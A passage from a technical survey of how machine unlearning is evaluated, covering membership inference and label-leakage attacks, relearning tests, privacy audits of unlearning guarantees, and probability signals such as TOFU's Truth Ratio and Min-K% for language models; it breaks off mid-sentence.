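Several methods can match the retrained model's accuracy if the developer stops them in time, but their entropies still differ greatly from the retrained model's. The attack classified 57.36% of the sea photographs as training members after retraining, 0.20% after Amnesiac and none after Bad Teacher. With longer training, the methods no longer match the retrained model's accuracy either.

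| Model | Removed sea photos in the correct broad class | Unseen sea photos in the correct broad class |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 80.08% | 83.60% |
| Amnesiac, 5 passes | 80.88% | 73.20% |
| Amnesiac, 20 passes | 0.00% | 23.60% |
| Bad Teacher, 5 passes | 80.88% | 75.40% |
| Bad Teacher, 20 passes | 14.00% | 54.20% |
| NatMU, 20 passes | 79.60% | 80.40% |

After 20 passes, the Bad Teacher model correctly classifies most sea photographs it was never trained on but few of those it was supposed to forget. Someone with one of the removed photographs could make a good guess from the predicted label alone that it had been removed. The model's overall test accuracy does not reveal this problem, since at 85.54% it is slightly above the retrained model's 84.66%.

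### Where the removed class's probability goes

A retrained model has to put the probability somewhere, and it doesn't do so at random. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, found that a CIFAR-10 classifier retrained without cars calls most of them trucks. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*.) They turned this into an attack on whole classes:

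1. Retrain a few models without the removed class.
2. For each remaining class, such as trucks, train a simple classifier to tell truck photographs from photographs of the other remaining classes, using only the model's raw score for "truck".
3. Apply it to photographs of cars, and count how many pass as trucks.
4. Take the class for which most cars pass. This is the nearest class.
5. Repeat the count for that class on the unlearned model, and compare it with the retrained models' count.

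The results below are averages over all ten CIFAR-10 classes. On the ordinary membership attack in the middle column, the original model scores 0.02 and the retrained model scores 100, so a high score means the removed images look like non-members.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Ordinary attack score | Removed images that pass as the nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 100 | 95% |
| Fine-tuned | 0% | 97 | 85% |
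| Random relabelling | 0% | 95 | 49% |
| Boundary Unlearning | 0% | 86 | 26% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 85 | 10% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96 | 10% |
| TREW (their own method) | 0% | 98 | 96% |

SalUn passes the first two tests easily but fails the third by 85 points, because its random wrong labels make "frog" as good an answer for a car as "truck". The attacker doesn't need the developer's data either. With one model retrained on a separate part of CIFAR-10's training images, 83% of cars passed as trucks in the retrained model, compared with 2% in SalUn's.

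TREW, short for Tilted REWeighting, fine-tunes the model towards an estimate of the retrained model's output. The estimate starts from the filter's rescaled probabilities $\tilde p_k$ and tilts them towards labels that resemble the removed one:

$$q_k = \frac{\tilde p_k\, e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_{j} \tilde p_j\, e^{\beta s_j}}$$

The sum runs over the remaining labels. The score $s_k$ measures how similar label $k$ is to the removed label, estimated from the last layer's parameters, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. In the hypothetical example above, similarities of 0.3 for "truck", 0.1 for "ship" and 0 for "cat" with $\beta = 10$ change the filter's output from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), which is close to the retrained output. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove that the tilted output is the closest to the original model's among all outputs with the same average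 similarity to the removed label.

Their experiments with cars show how much the tilt matters. In the retrained model, 90.1% of cars pass as trucks.

| Tilt $\beta$ | Cars that pass as trucks | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the filter's output) | 47.2% | 94.35% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 94.28% |
| 15 | 87.8% | 93.78% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 77.67% |

The paper treats a higher pass rate as more robust and prefers $\beta = 10$ over $\beta = 20$ only because of the damage to retained accuracy. But a pass rate of 98.6% is about as far above the retrained model's as 82.1% is below it, and an attacker can exploit either gap. On these figures, $\beta = 15$ would have been a better choice for cars.

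TREW's score on the nearest-class test should also be discounted somewhat, because the same observation about trucks inspired both the test and the method. In a separate experiment, an attacker learned to distinguish the outputs of unlearned models from those of retrained models, where 50% accuracy would be ideal. The attacker was right 71.1% of the time against TREW and 71.9% against SCRUB, which had scored very poorly on the nearest-class test. TREW reproduces the retrained model's most likely wrong label, but its outputs still differ in other ways.

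Predictions for a removed class can be more scattered when there are more labels. After Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed the willow tree class from a CIFAR-100 model, the model classified 25% of willows as palm trees, 17% as forests and 14% as oaks. For document classifiers, *Delete and Retain* (2025) examines which label a removed document would have received if its class had never existed, and compares probabilities over the remaining labels.

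### What entropy histograms miss

Chen and colleagues had tried to imitate the retrained model's outputs two years earlier. They developed two methods and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on the faces of ten celebrities. Boundary Shrink adds fairly strong noise to each forgotten image to push it towards a different label. It then trains the model to give the unaltered image the label that the original model gives the noisy version. Boundary Expanding adds an extra label, trains the model to give it to all the forgotten images, and then deletes that label.

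Chen and colleagues judged the result partly by histograms of entropy. The forgotten images had low entropies in the original model, like the rest of the training data, and clearly higher ones after retraining. They found that both of their methods gave a distribution similar to the retrained model's, while random relabelling pushed entropy much too high. They regard that excess as a Streisand effect, and for the same reason they judge membership attack results by how close they are to the retrained model's.

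The histogram can catch over-forgetting, but entropy doesn't depend on which class gets the highest probability, so a model could match the histogram and still classify cars as frogs. The nearest-class test suggests that something like this happened with Boundary Unlearning, where 26% of removed images were classified as the nearest class, compared with 95% after retraining. The comparison isn't exact, because the histograms came from a different network.

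The two papers also describe the retrained model differently. Chen and colleagues' plots show forgotten images scattered around the borders of other classes, with uncertain predictions, while Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' plots show cars merging with trucks. Both can be true of the same model if it usually ranks "truck" first for a car but is less sure than it would be about a real truck. In He and colleagues' results for the sea class, only about a quarter of the removed photographs had entropies low enough to pass for training data, which fits this explanation.

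### Finding the removed class without its photographs

An attacker can use a model's uncertainty to identify which class was removed. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* describes an attacker who has no photographs. For each label, the attacker starts with random noise and keeps adjusting it to raise the model's probability for that label. The result still looks like noise to a person, but the model's confidence is usually very high, except for a removed label, where it stays low. The attacker flags as removed every label whose top-class confidence is well below the average, or uses the entropy clustering described earlier.

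With full access to the model's parameters, the attack correctly classified 98.5% of labels as removed or kept when one class was missing. Against retrained models, it classified 99.75% to 100% correctly. The attack therefore works just as well when no influence of the removed data remains. It exposes private information, such as which customer left a face-recognition service, but its success doesn't show that unlearning failed. Matching the retrained model more closely wouldn't prevent the attack.

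The results for an attacker who can only query the model are much weaker than they appear. The paper reports success rates of about 77%, against a guessing rate of 50%. But each data set has ten classes, so answering "not removed" every time would score 90% when one class is gone. An attack that flags the right class along with two wrong ones would score 80%. It's impossible to tell from the average how often the attacker found the missing class. The retrained reference is also doubtful in one case, because it still labelled 28% of the removed class's images correctly on handwritten digits, which should hardly happen if it had never trained on that digit.

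*Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) presents an attack to infer whether a model once learned a class, which is information that retraining does protect. The attacker fine-tunes the model on candidate classes and measures how fast it learns them. The model relearns approximately unlearned classes faster than it learns classes it never trained on.

### Relearning a class from low-confidence points

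In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) test for a similar trace by trying to bring the class back without using any images. They need the unlearned model's parameters and the name of the removed class. They generate random lists of numbers in the form that the model's last layer takes as input, and run them through that layer. For each remaining label, they keep the lists that the model classifies most confidently. They relabel the least confident lists as the removed class. Then they retrain only the last layer on both groups and test it on real photographs.

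Low-confidence points are useful because they tend to lie near the borders between classes. If unlearning only moved those borders, the region that belonged to the removed class may still be recoverable. Real photographs of the removed class also got lower confidence than correctly labelled photographs of other classes, though the random points don't need to resemble the removed class's photographs.

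The relearning score combines $R_f$, the gain in accuracy on the removed class, with $R_r$, which is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the others:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}$$

A model that answers "car" to everything would recover accuracy on the removed class but lose it on the rest, so its score would be low. The table gives average accuracies on unseen CIFAR-10 images of the removed class, with the formula applied to those averages. DELETE is another recent unlearning method.

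| Model | Accuracy before relearning | Accuracy after relearning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned | 0% | 32% | 0.48 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 33% | 0.49 |
| SalUn | 8% | 81% | 0.82 |
| DELETE | 0% | 95% | 0.96 |
| Bad Teacher | 1% | 96% | 0.95 |

The retrained model scored 33% without ever training on the class, so what it learned from the other nine classes must be enough to pick out a third of the photographs. Without this baseline, SCRUB would seem to have left a substantial trace. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained model's score for the same class and treat only the excess as evidence of incomplete forgetting. By that measure, DELETE and Bad Teacher did badly, although their forget accuracy was close to zero.

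SCRUB matches retraining on this test but fails the nearest-class test, so neither test can replace the other. A failure to relearn a class also doesn't show that the class is gone. When Dehghani and colleagues removed five CIFAR-100 classes at once with DELETE, their relearning procedure recovered nothing. An older attack that uses five real photographs of a removed class restored accuracy to 39% on the same model, compared with 8% on the retrained one.

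## Testing each example separately

An unlearned model can match a retrained one on average and still differ from it on nearly every forgotten photograph. Suppose a forget set contains equal numbers of easy cat photographs, which show the whole animal in good light, and hard ones, which show a tail behind a curtain. The table gives typical values of logit-scaled confidence (the log-odds of the correct label), with that label's probability in brackets.

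| Photographs | Models that never trained on them | Models that trained on them, then unlearned them |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 (0.95) | 1 (0.73) |
| Hard | 1 (0.73) | 3 (0.95) |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

The unlearning method has over-forgotten the easy photographs and under-forgotten the hard ones. Both columns contain the same mixture of ones and threes, so their averages and histograms are identical and no population attack can do better than guessing. But an attacker who knows what models normally output for each photograph could detect both errors.

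Real methods make errors of this kind because the developer doesn't know where to stop for each example. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. They ran SCRUB on CIFAR-10 and tracked how plausible its outputs on individual photographs would be if they came from a retrained model. The outputs for different photographs came closest to a retrained model's at different times, and many then overshot. Rewinding picks one stopping point for the whole forget set, so it cannot stop at the right time for every photograph.

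### From LiRA to U-LiRA

*First Principles* introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which builds a separate decision rule for each example. The attacker weighs two hypotheses about a model $\theta$. Either it comes from the family $Q_1$ of models trained with the photograph, or it comes from the family $Q_0$ of models trained without it. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\theta \mid Q_1)}{P(\theta \mid Q_0)}$$

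By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more members than a cut-off on this ratio.

Nobody can compute the ratio for a network with millions of parameters, so the attacker approximates it. Shadow models stand in for the two families, and a single number, the logit-scaled confidence $\phi$ on that photograph, replaces the parameters. The attacker then fits a normal distribution to each family's values:

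$$\Lambda \approx \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\,\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\,\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}$$

This needs a change before it can test unlearning, because a model that has unlearned a photograph no longer behaves like one that simply trained on it. Hayes and colleagues therefore redefined $Q_1$ as the family of models that trained on the photograph and then unlearned it. Their version, U-LiRA, has five steps:

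1. Train a shadow model on data that include the photograph, unlearn the photograph, and record $\phi$.
2. Train a shadow model on the same data without the photograph, and record $\phi$.
3. Repeat both steps many times with different data, and fit a normal distribution to each group of values.
4. Compute $\phi$ for the model under test, and find the height of each curve at that value.
5. Divide the height of the first curve by the sum of the two heights. This is the membership probability, and the attacker calls the photograph forgotten if it is above one half.

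For example, suppose five shadow models that unlearned an easy cat photograph give $\phi$ values of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and five that never trained on it give 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. The means are 1 and 3, and both standard deviations are 0.79. The model under test gives "cat" a probability of about 0.77, so $\phi$ is 1.2. At that value the first curve has a height of 0.49 and the second a height of 0.038. The likelihood ratio is about 13, and the membership probability is

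$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.038} \approx 0.93$$

The attacker concludes that the model once trained on this photograph. For a hard photograph, the two curves swap positions, so the same output of 0.77 gives a membership probability of only 0.07. A population attack that uses true-label probability has to classify both photographs the same way.

If unlearning worked perfectly, the two curves would coincide and the membership probability would be one half for every photograph.

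### How much the population attacks missed

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so about 128 classifiers had trained on each image. From each classifier they unlearned 40 forget sets of 200 random images from one class. They used half of the resulting 10,240 unlearned models as shadow models and half as targets. For each image in the class, U-LiRA used 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

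Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population attack both had an accuracy above 78%. The two most effective unlearning methods were SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which fine-tunes the model on the retained images while pushing its parameters towards zero. After these methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the population attack's. If the population attack's accuracy were 54%, U-LiRA's would be between 58% and 62%. The population attack did worse even though it used labelled outputs from the model under attack, while U-LiRA used only shadow models for training.

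An accuracy of around 60% is still low, and these classifiers were fairly easy to attack. They had trained on half the usual data without image variations, and their test accuracy was only 73%. The results for individual images are more worrying, because every unlearning method made some of the forgotten images easier to identify than before.

Luck also affects which images are exposed. For one image, Hayes and colleagues built 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order they processed the data. The average membership probability was above 0.9, but U-LiRA wrongly classified the image as unseen in ten of the models. Failing to detect an image in one unlearned model is therefore weak evidence that it will go undetected in another model produced by the same method.

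### Random strings that became visible again

Hayes and colleagues repeated the comparison on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 examples of their own, which consisted of 100 random strings, 100 invented pieces of private information such as a person's salary, and 100 false answers to harmless questions. The fine-tuned model could reproduce all 300. They then unlearned one group of 100 at a time and ran U-LiRA on the losses, using ten shadow models that had unlearned the group and ten that had never trained on it.

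For the private information and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher through all ten passes of unlearning. For the random strings, the model's losses rose as Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned it on the retained examples. After two passes, these losses overlapped heavily with those of models that had never trained on the strings, and the attack became much less accurate. From the third pass onwards the losses moved beyond that range, and by the tenth the strings were as easy to identify as before unlearning.

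Hayes and colleagues also tried to stop unlearning each string at the right point. They computed the average log-probability that models trained without the string gave it, and excluded the string from further unlearning once its log-probability fell to that level. Many of the excluded strings kept losing probability anyway, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time when unlearning ended.

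### Hiding the data is not the same as matching retraining

Georgiev and colleagues point out that a ruined model can pass U-LiRA too. They therefore compare unlearned models with retrained ones directly, using a measure called the KL divergence of margins (KLoM). The margin measures how far the correct label is ahead of the others. For each example $x$, they collect the margins from 100 retrained models and 100 unlearned ones, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

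$$\text{KLoM}(x) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(R_x \,\|\, U_x\big)$$

Here $R_x$ is the distribution for the retrained models and $U_x$ the one for the unlearned models. The divergence is never negative, so errors on different examples cannot cancel. For two bell curves with the same width, it is

$$\frac{(\mu_R - \mu_U)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

When the margin is logit-scaled confidence, this gives 3.2 for both the easy and the hard cat photographs above, although the average difference between the two groups of models is zero.

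Georgiev and colleagues apply the measure to retained and unseen examples as well as forgotten ones, and report the 95th percentile so that poor results on a minority of examples affect the score. By this standard, earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. Fine-tuning the original model towards a retrained model's outputs on each example worked much better, and came close to full retraining with less than 5% of the compute. A real developer doesn't have those outputs, so Georgiev and colleagues also estimated them from each training example's effect on each prediction, and the results were nearly as good. Their best estimates required training thousands of models, and their comparison leaves out this one-off computation.

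*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RULI, a framework that tests privacy and similarity to retraining separately. Both tests take models that trained on an example and then unlearned it, and compare their outputs on that example with those of other models. In the privacy test, the other models never trained on the example but have unlearned different ones. An outsider who has only the unlearned model and can train shadow models could use this test as an attack. In the efficacy test, the other models are ordinary retrained models. This test is meant for developers, who can train both kinds of model.

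Naderloui and colleagues object that U-LiRA confuses the two questions by using retrained models as the reference in a privacy attack. The objection holds for U-LiRA's published algorithm and for the PaLM 2 experiment. On CIFAR-10, though, Hayes and colleagues took both groups of shadow models from models that had been through unlearning, as RULI does.

### Choosing the most vulnerable examples

RULI also differs in which examples it tests. Naderloui and colleagues first ran LiRA on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers to find 600 vulnerable images, which the models memorise strongly, and 600 protected ones, which they hardly memorise. They then mixed both kinds in the forget sets but attacked only the vulnerable images. The table compares the results with those for random images. Each result comes from one training and unlearning run, and "identified" means the share of forgotten images that the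 attack flagged at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Unlearning method | Random images: attack accuracy | Random images: identified | Vulnerable images: attack accuracy | Vulnerable images: identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 48.0% | 1% | 53.4% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 51.8% | 3% | 68.3% | 8.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 54.8% | 7% | 68.5% | 22.8% |
| Gradient ascent and fine-tuning together | 52.8% | 4% | 72.4% | 18.5% |

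On random images, all four methods look nearly safe. On vulnerable images, SCRUB and gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning have almost the same attack accuracy, and their forget accuracies are about equally far from the retrained model's. But the attack identifies nearly three times as many images after gradient ascent and fine-tuning as after SCRUB. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that mixing vulnerable images with protected ones makes the vulnerable ones harder to unlearn, because each training step averages over a batch and the protected images dilute the change required to unlearn the vulnerable ones.

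Most of the increase comes from the choice of images rather than from the new attack, RULI. Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own version of U-LiRA and averaged ten runs on SCRUB. U-LiRA's accuracy rose from 53.8% on random images of one class to 62.8% on vulnerable images, where RULI reached 65.5%. On ℓ1-sparse unlearning, U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI, at 55.7% against 54.4%. An evaluator who already has U-LiRA would therefore gain more from testing vulnerable images than from switching to RULI.

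The efficacy test reverses the ranking of the two best methods. On vulnerable images, it distinguished ℓ1-sparse models from retrained ones 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.4% for SCRUB. ℓ1-sparse unlearning hides these images better than SCRUB but resembles retraining less, probably because it changes the outputs for forgotten and unseen images in similar ways, making both differ from a retrained model's outputs.

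As an earlier section described, Spartalis and colleagues found that unlearned Vision Transformers had almost the same attack scores as retrained ones. RULI's results also make that finding less reassuring. Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned a different transformer on TinyImageNet and used SCRUB to remove random images. A population attack was 49.8% accurate, which would usually count as perfect privacy, but RULI was 57.0% accurate. Naderloui and colleagues also removed seven-word sequences from two small language models. After gradient ascent, RULI identified up to 54% of the sequences at a false-positive rate of 1%.

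### Using an attack to test a guarantee

Certified unlearning methods have the formal guarantee described earlier, in which $\varepsilon$ limits how far the likelihood of any result can differ from its likelihood after retraining. A successful attack can disprove such a guarantee by showing that $\varepsilon$ must be larger than claimed. Suppose an attacker flags 20% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained ones. If the allowance $\delta$ is zero and sampling error is negligible, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 20$, or about 3.

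A single yes-or-no test cannot reveal a very large $\varepsilon$, because its false alarms would have to be astronomically rare. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, therefore make many guesses about the same model:

1. Divide a pool of examples into $m$ batches.
2. Choose half of the batches at random, train a model on them and the retained data, and then unlearn them.
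3. Guess from the unlearned model's outputs which batches it trained on, skipping the uncertain ones if there are many. The guesses rely on bell curves for each example, as in U-LiRA.
4. Repeat with new random choices, and convert the average number of correct guesses into a lower limit on $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence.

A small case shows how the conversion works. With six batches there are 20 ways to choose three. If the guarantee holds, every choice leads to a model within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, so any two choices are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. The chance of guessing all six batches correctly is then at most

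$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon} + 19}$$

An auditor who is right half the time over a very large number of runs has shown that $e^{2\varepsilon}$ is at least 19, so $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1.5.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran the audit on small CIFAR-100 classifiers with random forget sets. The lower limit on $\varepsilon$ was 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning and 81.5 for fine-tuning alone. A guarantee at that level would be worthless, since $e^{80}$ has 35 digits. The worst result, 142.5, came from a method that does have a proven guarantee, which estimates the effect of removal from second derivatives of the loss. The proof assumes that the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), but the loss of a deep network isn't, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

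Two methods whose guarantees cover deep networks gave very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$. One, model clipping, limits the size of the parameters and adds noise while unlearning. Its lower bound was about zero even when its guarantee was as loose as $\varepsilon = 100{,}000$.

The contrast is partly due to the audit's settings. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 4,500 batches of one image each for methods without a valid guarantee, but six batches of 750 for certified methods, because smaller batches leave too weak a trace. With six batches and the 100 runs they used for model clipping, even perfect guesses could not have established an $\varepsilon$ above about 3.2. The result near zero is well below that limit, so the auditor did fail to find a trace, though a stronger attack might find one. In a much simpler experiment with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$, the better of two audits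 established only 2.5.

The limits also depend on the data. Gradient ascent, which did badly on CIFAR-100, had a lower limit of only 0.17 on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The audit tests one method on one model and data set, so a good result may not hold if any of these changes.

### When a cheaper attack is enough

Hayes and colleagues found that the population attack and U-LiRA ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order on CIFAR-10, although U-LiRA's scores were much higher. Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) cite this finding in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* to justify using simple attacks. They tested 360 combinations of settings to see whether an addition to existing methods improved them. They needed only a relative comparison, and training shadow models for each combination would have taken an enormous amount of compute.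 Their use of the finding is sensible but doesn't confirm it, since they didn't run U-LiRA.

In RULI's figures, the four methods rank in the same order for random and vulnerable images when compared by the share of images identified at a false-positive rate of 1%. This further suggests that a quick test may be enough to choose the method that hides data best. But such a test is a poor guide to how exposed people are, and it may lead to the wrong choice if the aim is to match retraining, as the results for ℓ1-sparse unlearning show.

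The most obvious weakness of per-example attacks is the amount of computation they need. For 1,200 target images with 30 unlearned shadow models each, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much computation as training one shadow model, compared with 36 times for RULI. Even RULI would be impractical for a large language model that took months to train. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), a theoretical model of how regulators might check compliance, includes this trade-off by making an auditor pay for each additional test.

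U-LiRA also assumes that outputs follow bell curves, and it can fail without warning when they don't. Hayes and colleagues constructed an example in which the unlearned outputs formed two humps with nearly the same mean and variance as the single hump of unseen outputs. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while an attack that used smoothed histograms was right nearly 80% of the time. For one real CIFAR-10 image with skewed outputs, U-LiRA was right 50.1% of the time and the histogram attack 55.6%. A developer could produce two-humped outputs on purpose, without retraining the model, and so lower the U-LiRA score without unlearning anything. Smoothed histograms avoid this problem but generally need more shadow models to be reliable.

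U-LiRA and RULI assume an attacker who knows the training and unlearning procedures and has similar data, though few real attackers have this knowledge and data. Hayes and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that developers rarely specify which attackers they want to protect against.

### What happens to the examples that stay

Unlearning can affect people who never asked for removal. Hayes and colleagues ran their attack on retained CIFAR-10 images and found that SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning had each made more than half of them easier to identify as training data. Combining gradient ascent on the forget set with fine-tuning on the retain set did the same to nearly 70%. Hayes and colleagues think this happens because many methods fine-tune on the retained images, which can make the model overfit to them more. If so, even a method that thoroughly removes the forget set could reduce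 the privacy of people whose data is retained.

Naderloui and colleagues found a different kind of harm, in which the model becomes less accurate on retained images. They kept some of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images in the training data and measured how many the model still labelled correctly after unlearning others.

| Model | Accuracy on all retained images | Accuracy on vulnerable retained images |
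|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Gradient ascent and fine-tuning together | 96.9% | 81.0% |
| SCRUB | 97.6% | 70.1% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 94.4% | 62.5% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 94.8% | 45.1% |

After ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the model misclassifies more than half of the vulnerable images, even though the overall accuracies in the middle column look acceptable. The model depends on having memorised these images because they are too unusual for it to predict their labels from similar ones.

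The two findings are compatible because extra fine-tuning can make the model more confident about typical retained images while the unlearning step erases what the model had memorised about unusual ones. An evaluator should therefore also run a per-example test on the retain set, and check accuracy separately on that set's most vulnerable examples.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) reports that retained examples become more exposed even after full retraining. Its population attack classified 82% of retained CIFAR-100 images as training data on the original model and more than 90% on the retrained one. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover only retained images. If the attack also classified more unseen images as training data after retraining, the increase may only reflect a greater tendency to label any image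 that way.

### Attackers who saw the model before removal

All the attacks described so far use only the final model. An attacker who also queried the original model can compare the two models' outputs. Suppose the model gives a photograph's correct label a probability of 0.99 before removal and 0.81 afterwards. The drop suggests that the photograph was in the forget set. A photograph that gets 0.99 both times was probably retained, and one that gets 0.81 both times was probably never in the training data.

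Fu and colleagues based an attack on this idea. The attacker trains a shadow model, makes it unlearn part of its training data, and records the probability it assigns to each example's true label before and after unlearning. A small neural network then learns to classify examples as forgotten, retained or unseen from these two probabilities alone, or from their sum and difference. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

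| How the developer removed the CIFAR-100 images | Images the attack sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 80.0% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 80.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 74.9% |
| SCRUB | 73.6% |

An older attack that uses the full lists of probabilities from both models sorted only 62% of examples correctly after retraining. The success rate varies a lot between data sets. For retrained models, it was 92.5% on TinyImageNet but only 59.3% on CINIC-10, a larger collection with ten classes.

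Retraining did no better than the approximate methods, and worse than two of them. This is because the more completely a method removes an example's influence, the more the output changes, and the easier it is to notice that the developer removed something. As with the attacks that identify a removed class, a successful attack does not show that unlearning failed. An evaluator who used this attack to compare methods would favor those that change the outputs least. If a method did nothing, the attack could not distinguish forgotten examples from retained ones.

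The same comparison can expose the people who stay. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider a user who requests the deletion of some data and then uses the two models to find out whose data remains. Their signal is the change in true-label probability:

$$\Delta = p_y^{\text{after}} - p_y^{\text{before}}$$

The model has memorised the retained images, so its confidence in them hardly changes, while its confidence in unseen images changes more. The change, $\Delta$, always lies between −1 and 1, so the attack converts it to $\ln\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}$, which can take any real value. It then fits one normal distribution to all the retained images and another to all the unseen ones. Because each distribution describes a whole group of images, this is a population attack, despite its similarity to LiRA. It also needs fewer shadow models than LiRA.

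Researchers retrained ResNet-18 classifiers without 5% of the data and applied the same kind of test to each model alone and to the change between models.

| Data set | Original model only | Retrained model only | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

Some of the change may not be due to the deleted data. On CIFAR-10, retraining without 5% of the images lowered accuracy on validation images from 81% to 67%, far more than such a small deletion should cause. Two networks with different random starting points also tend to agree on images they both memorised and disagree on others, so an attacker might learn almost as much from two models trained on the same data. The SVHN result is more convincing in one respect, because accuracy fell by less than a point and the attack still gained about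 12 points.

Protecting against these attacks can reduce a model's accuracy. Xue and colleagues tried differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of each example. It lowered their attack's score against retrained models to between 51% and 53%, close to guessing, but also cut the classifiers' accuracy by 33% to 43%. Fu and colleagues compared differential privacy with returning only the predicted label and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. All three weakened their attack, and dropout gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

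## Probability and entropy signals in language models

A classifier makes one prediction per photograph, while a language model makes one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. For each prediction, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the question and the text so far. A ten-token answer therefore has ten true-label probabilities and ten entropies, which evaluators combine in several ways. These methods can give conflicting results because often only one or two tokens express the fact that the developer wants to remove.

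### Scoring a known answer

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a language model on the full set and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. An evaluator can also produce a retrained model with little compute, by repeating the fine-tuning without the authors to be forgotten.

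Their first signal is the length-normalised probability of the reference answer:

$$P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|a|} p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})\Big)^{1/|a|}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer, $|a|$ is its number of tokens, and $a_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. The exponent turns the product into a geometric mean, so long answers don't score lower just for being long. At each position the model receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have generated different ones. The negative logarithm of this mean is the average loss per token, which is also used as a membership signal.

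Fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact wording in the training data, so a model might lose the wording and keep the fact. Maini and colleagues therefore also compute a Truth Ratio, which uses a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ written in the same format:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

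If the paraphrase has a normalised probability of 0.60 and the wrong answers average 0.15, the ratio is 0.25 and the model gives the correct answer much more probability. If both are 0.20, the ratio is 1 and the model gives them equal probability. A ratio above 1 means that the wrong answers get more probability on average. For a forgotten author, the target is the retrained model's ratio. This need not be 1, because some wrong answers are less plausible than others even to a model that has never trained on the author. Maini and colleagues therefore use a statistical test to compare the ratios of the unlearned and retrained models.

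Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed this target in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*. They agree that a model without the knowledge should give correct and incorrect answers similar probabilities, but they score the forget set with $1 - \min(R, 1/R)$, where higher is better. This score is zero when $R$ is 1, so the model they describe as ignorant gets the worst possible score.

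### Signals for longer texts

Some text, such as a list that repeats the same line, is easy to predict and has a low loss whether or not the model has trained on it. Zlib-scaled loss corrects for this by dividing the text's total loss by its size after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression tool. It helps little with a ten-word answer, because zlib barely compresses such short strings.

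Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens. The evaluator takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, a set called $E$ below, and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model gives a very low probability, such as an unusual name. Training on the text raises those probabilities, so a score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

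Min-K%++ first adjusts each token for how uncertain the prediction was:

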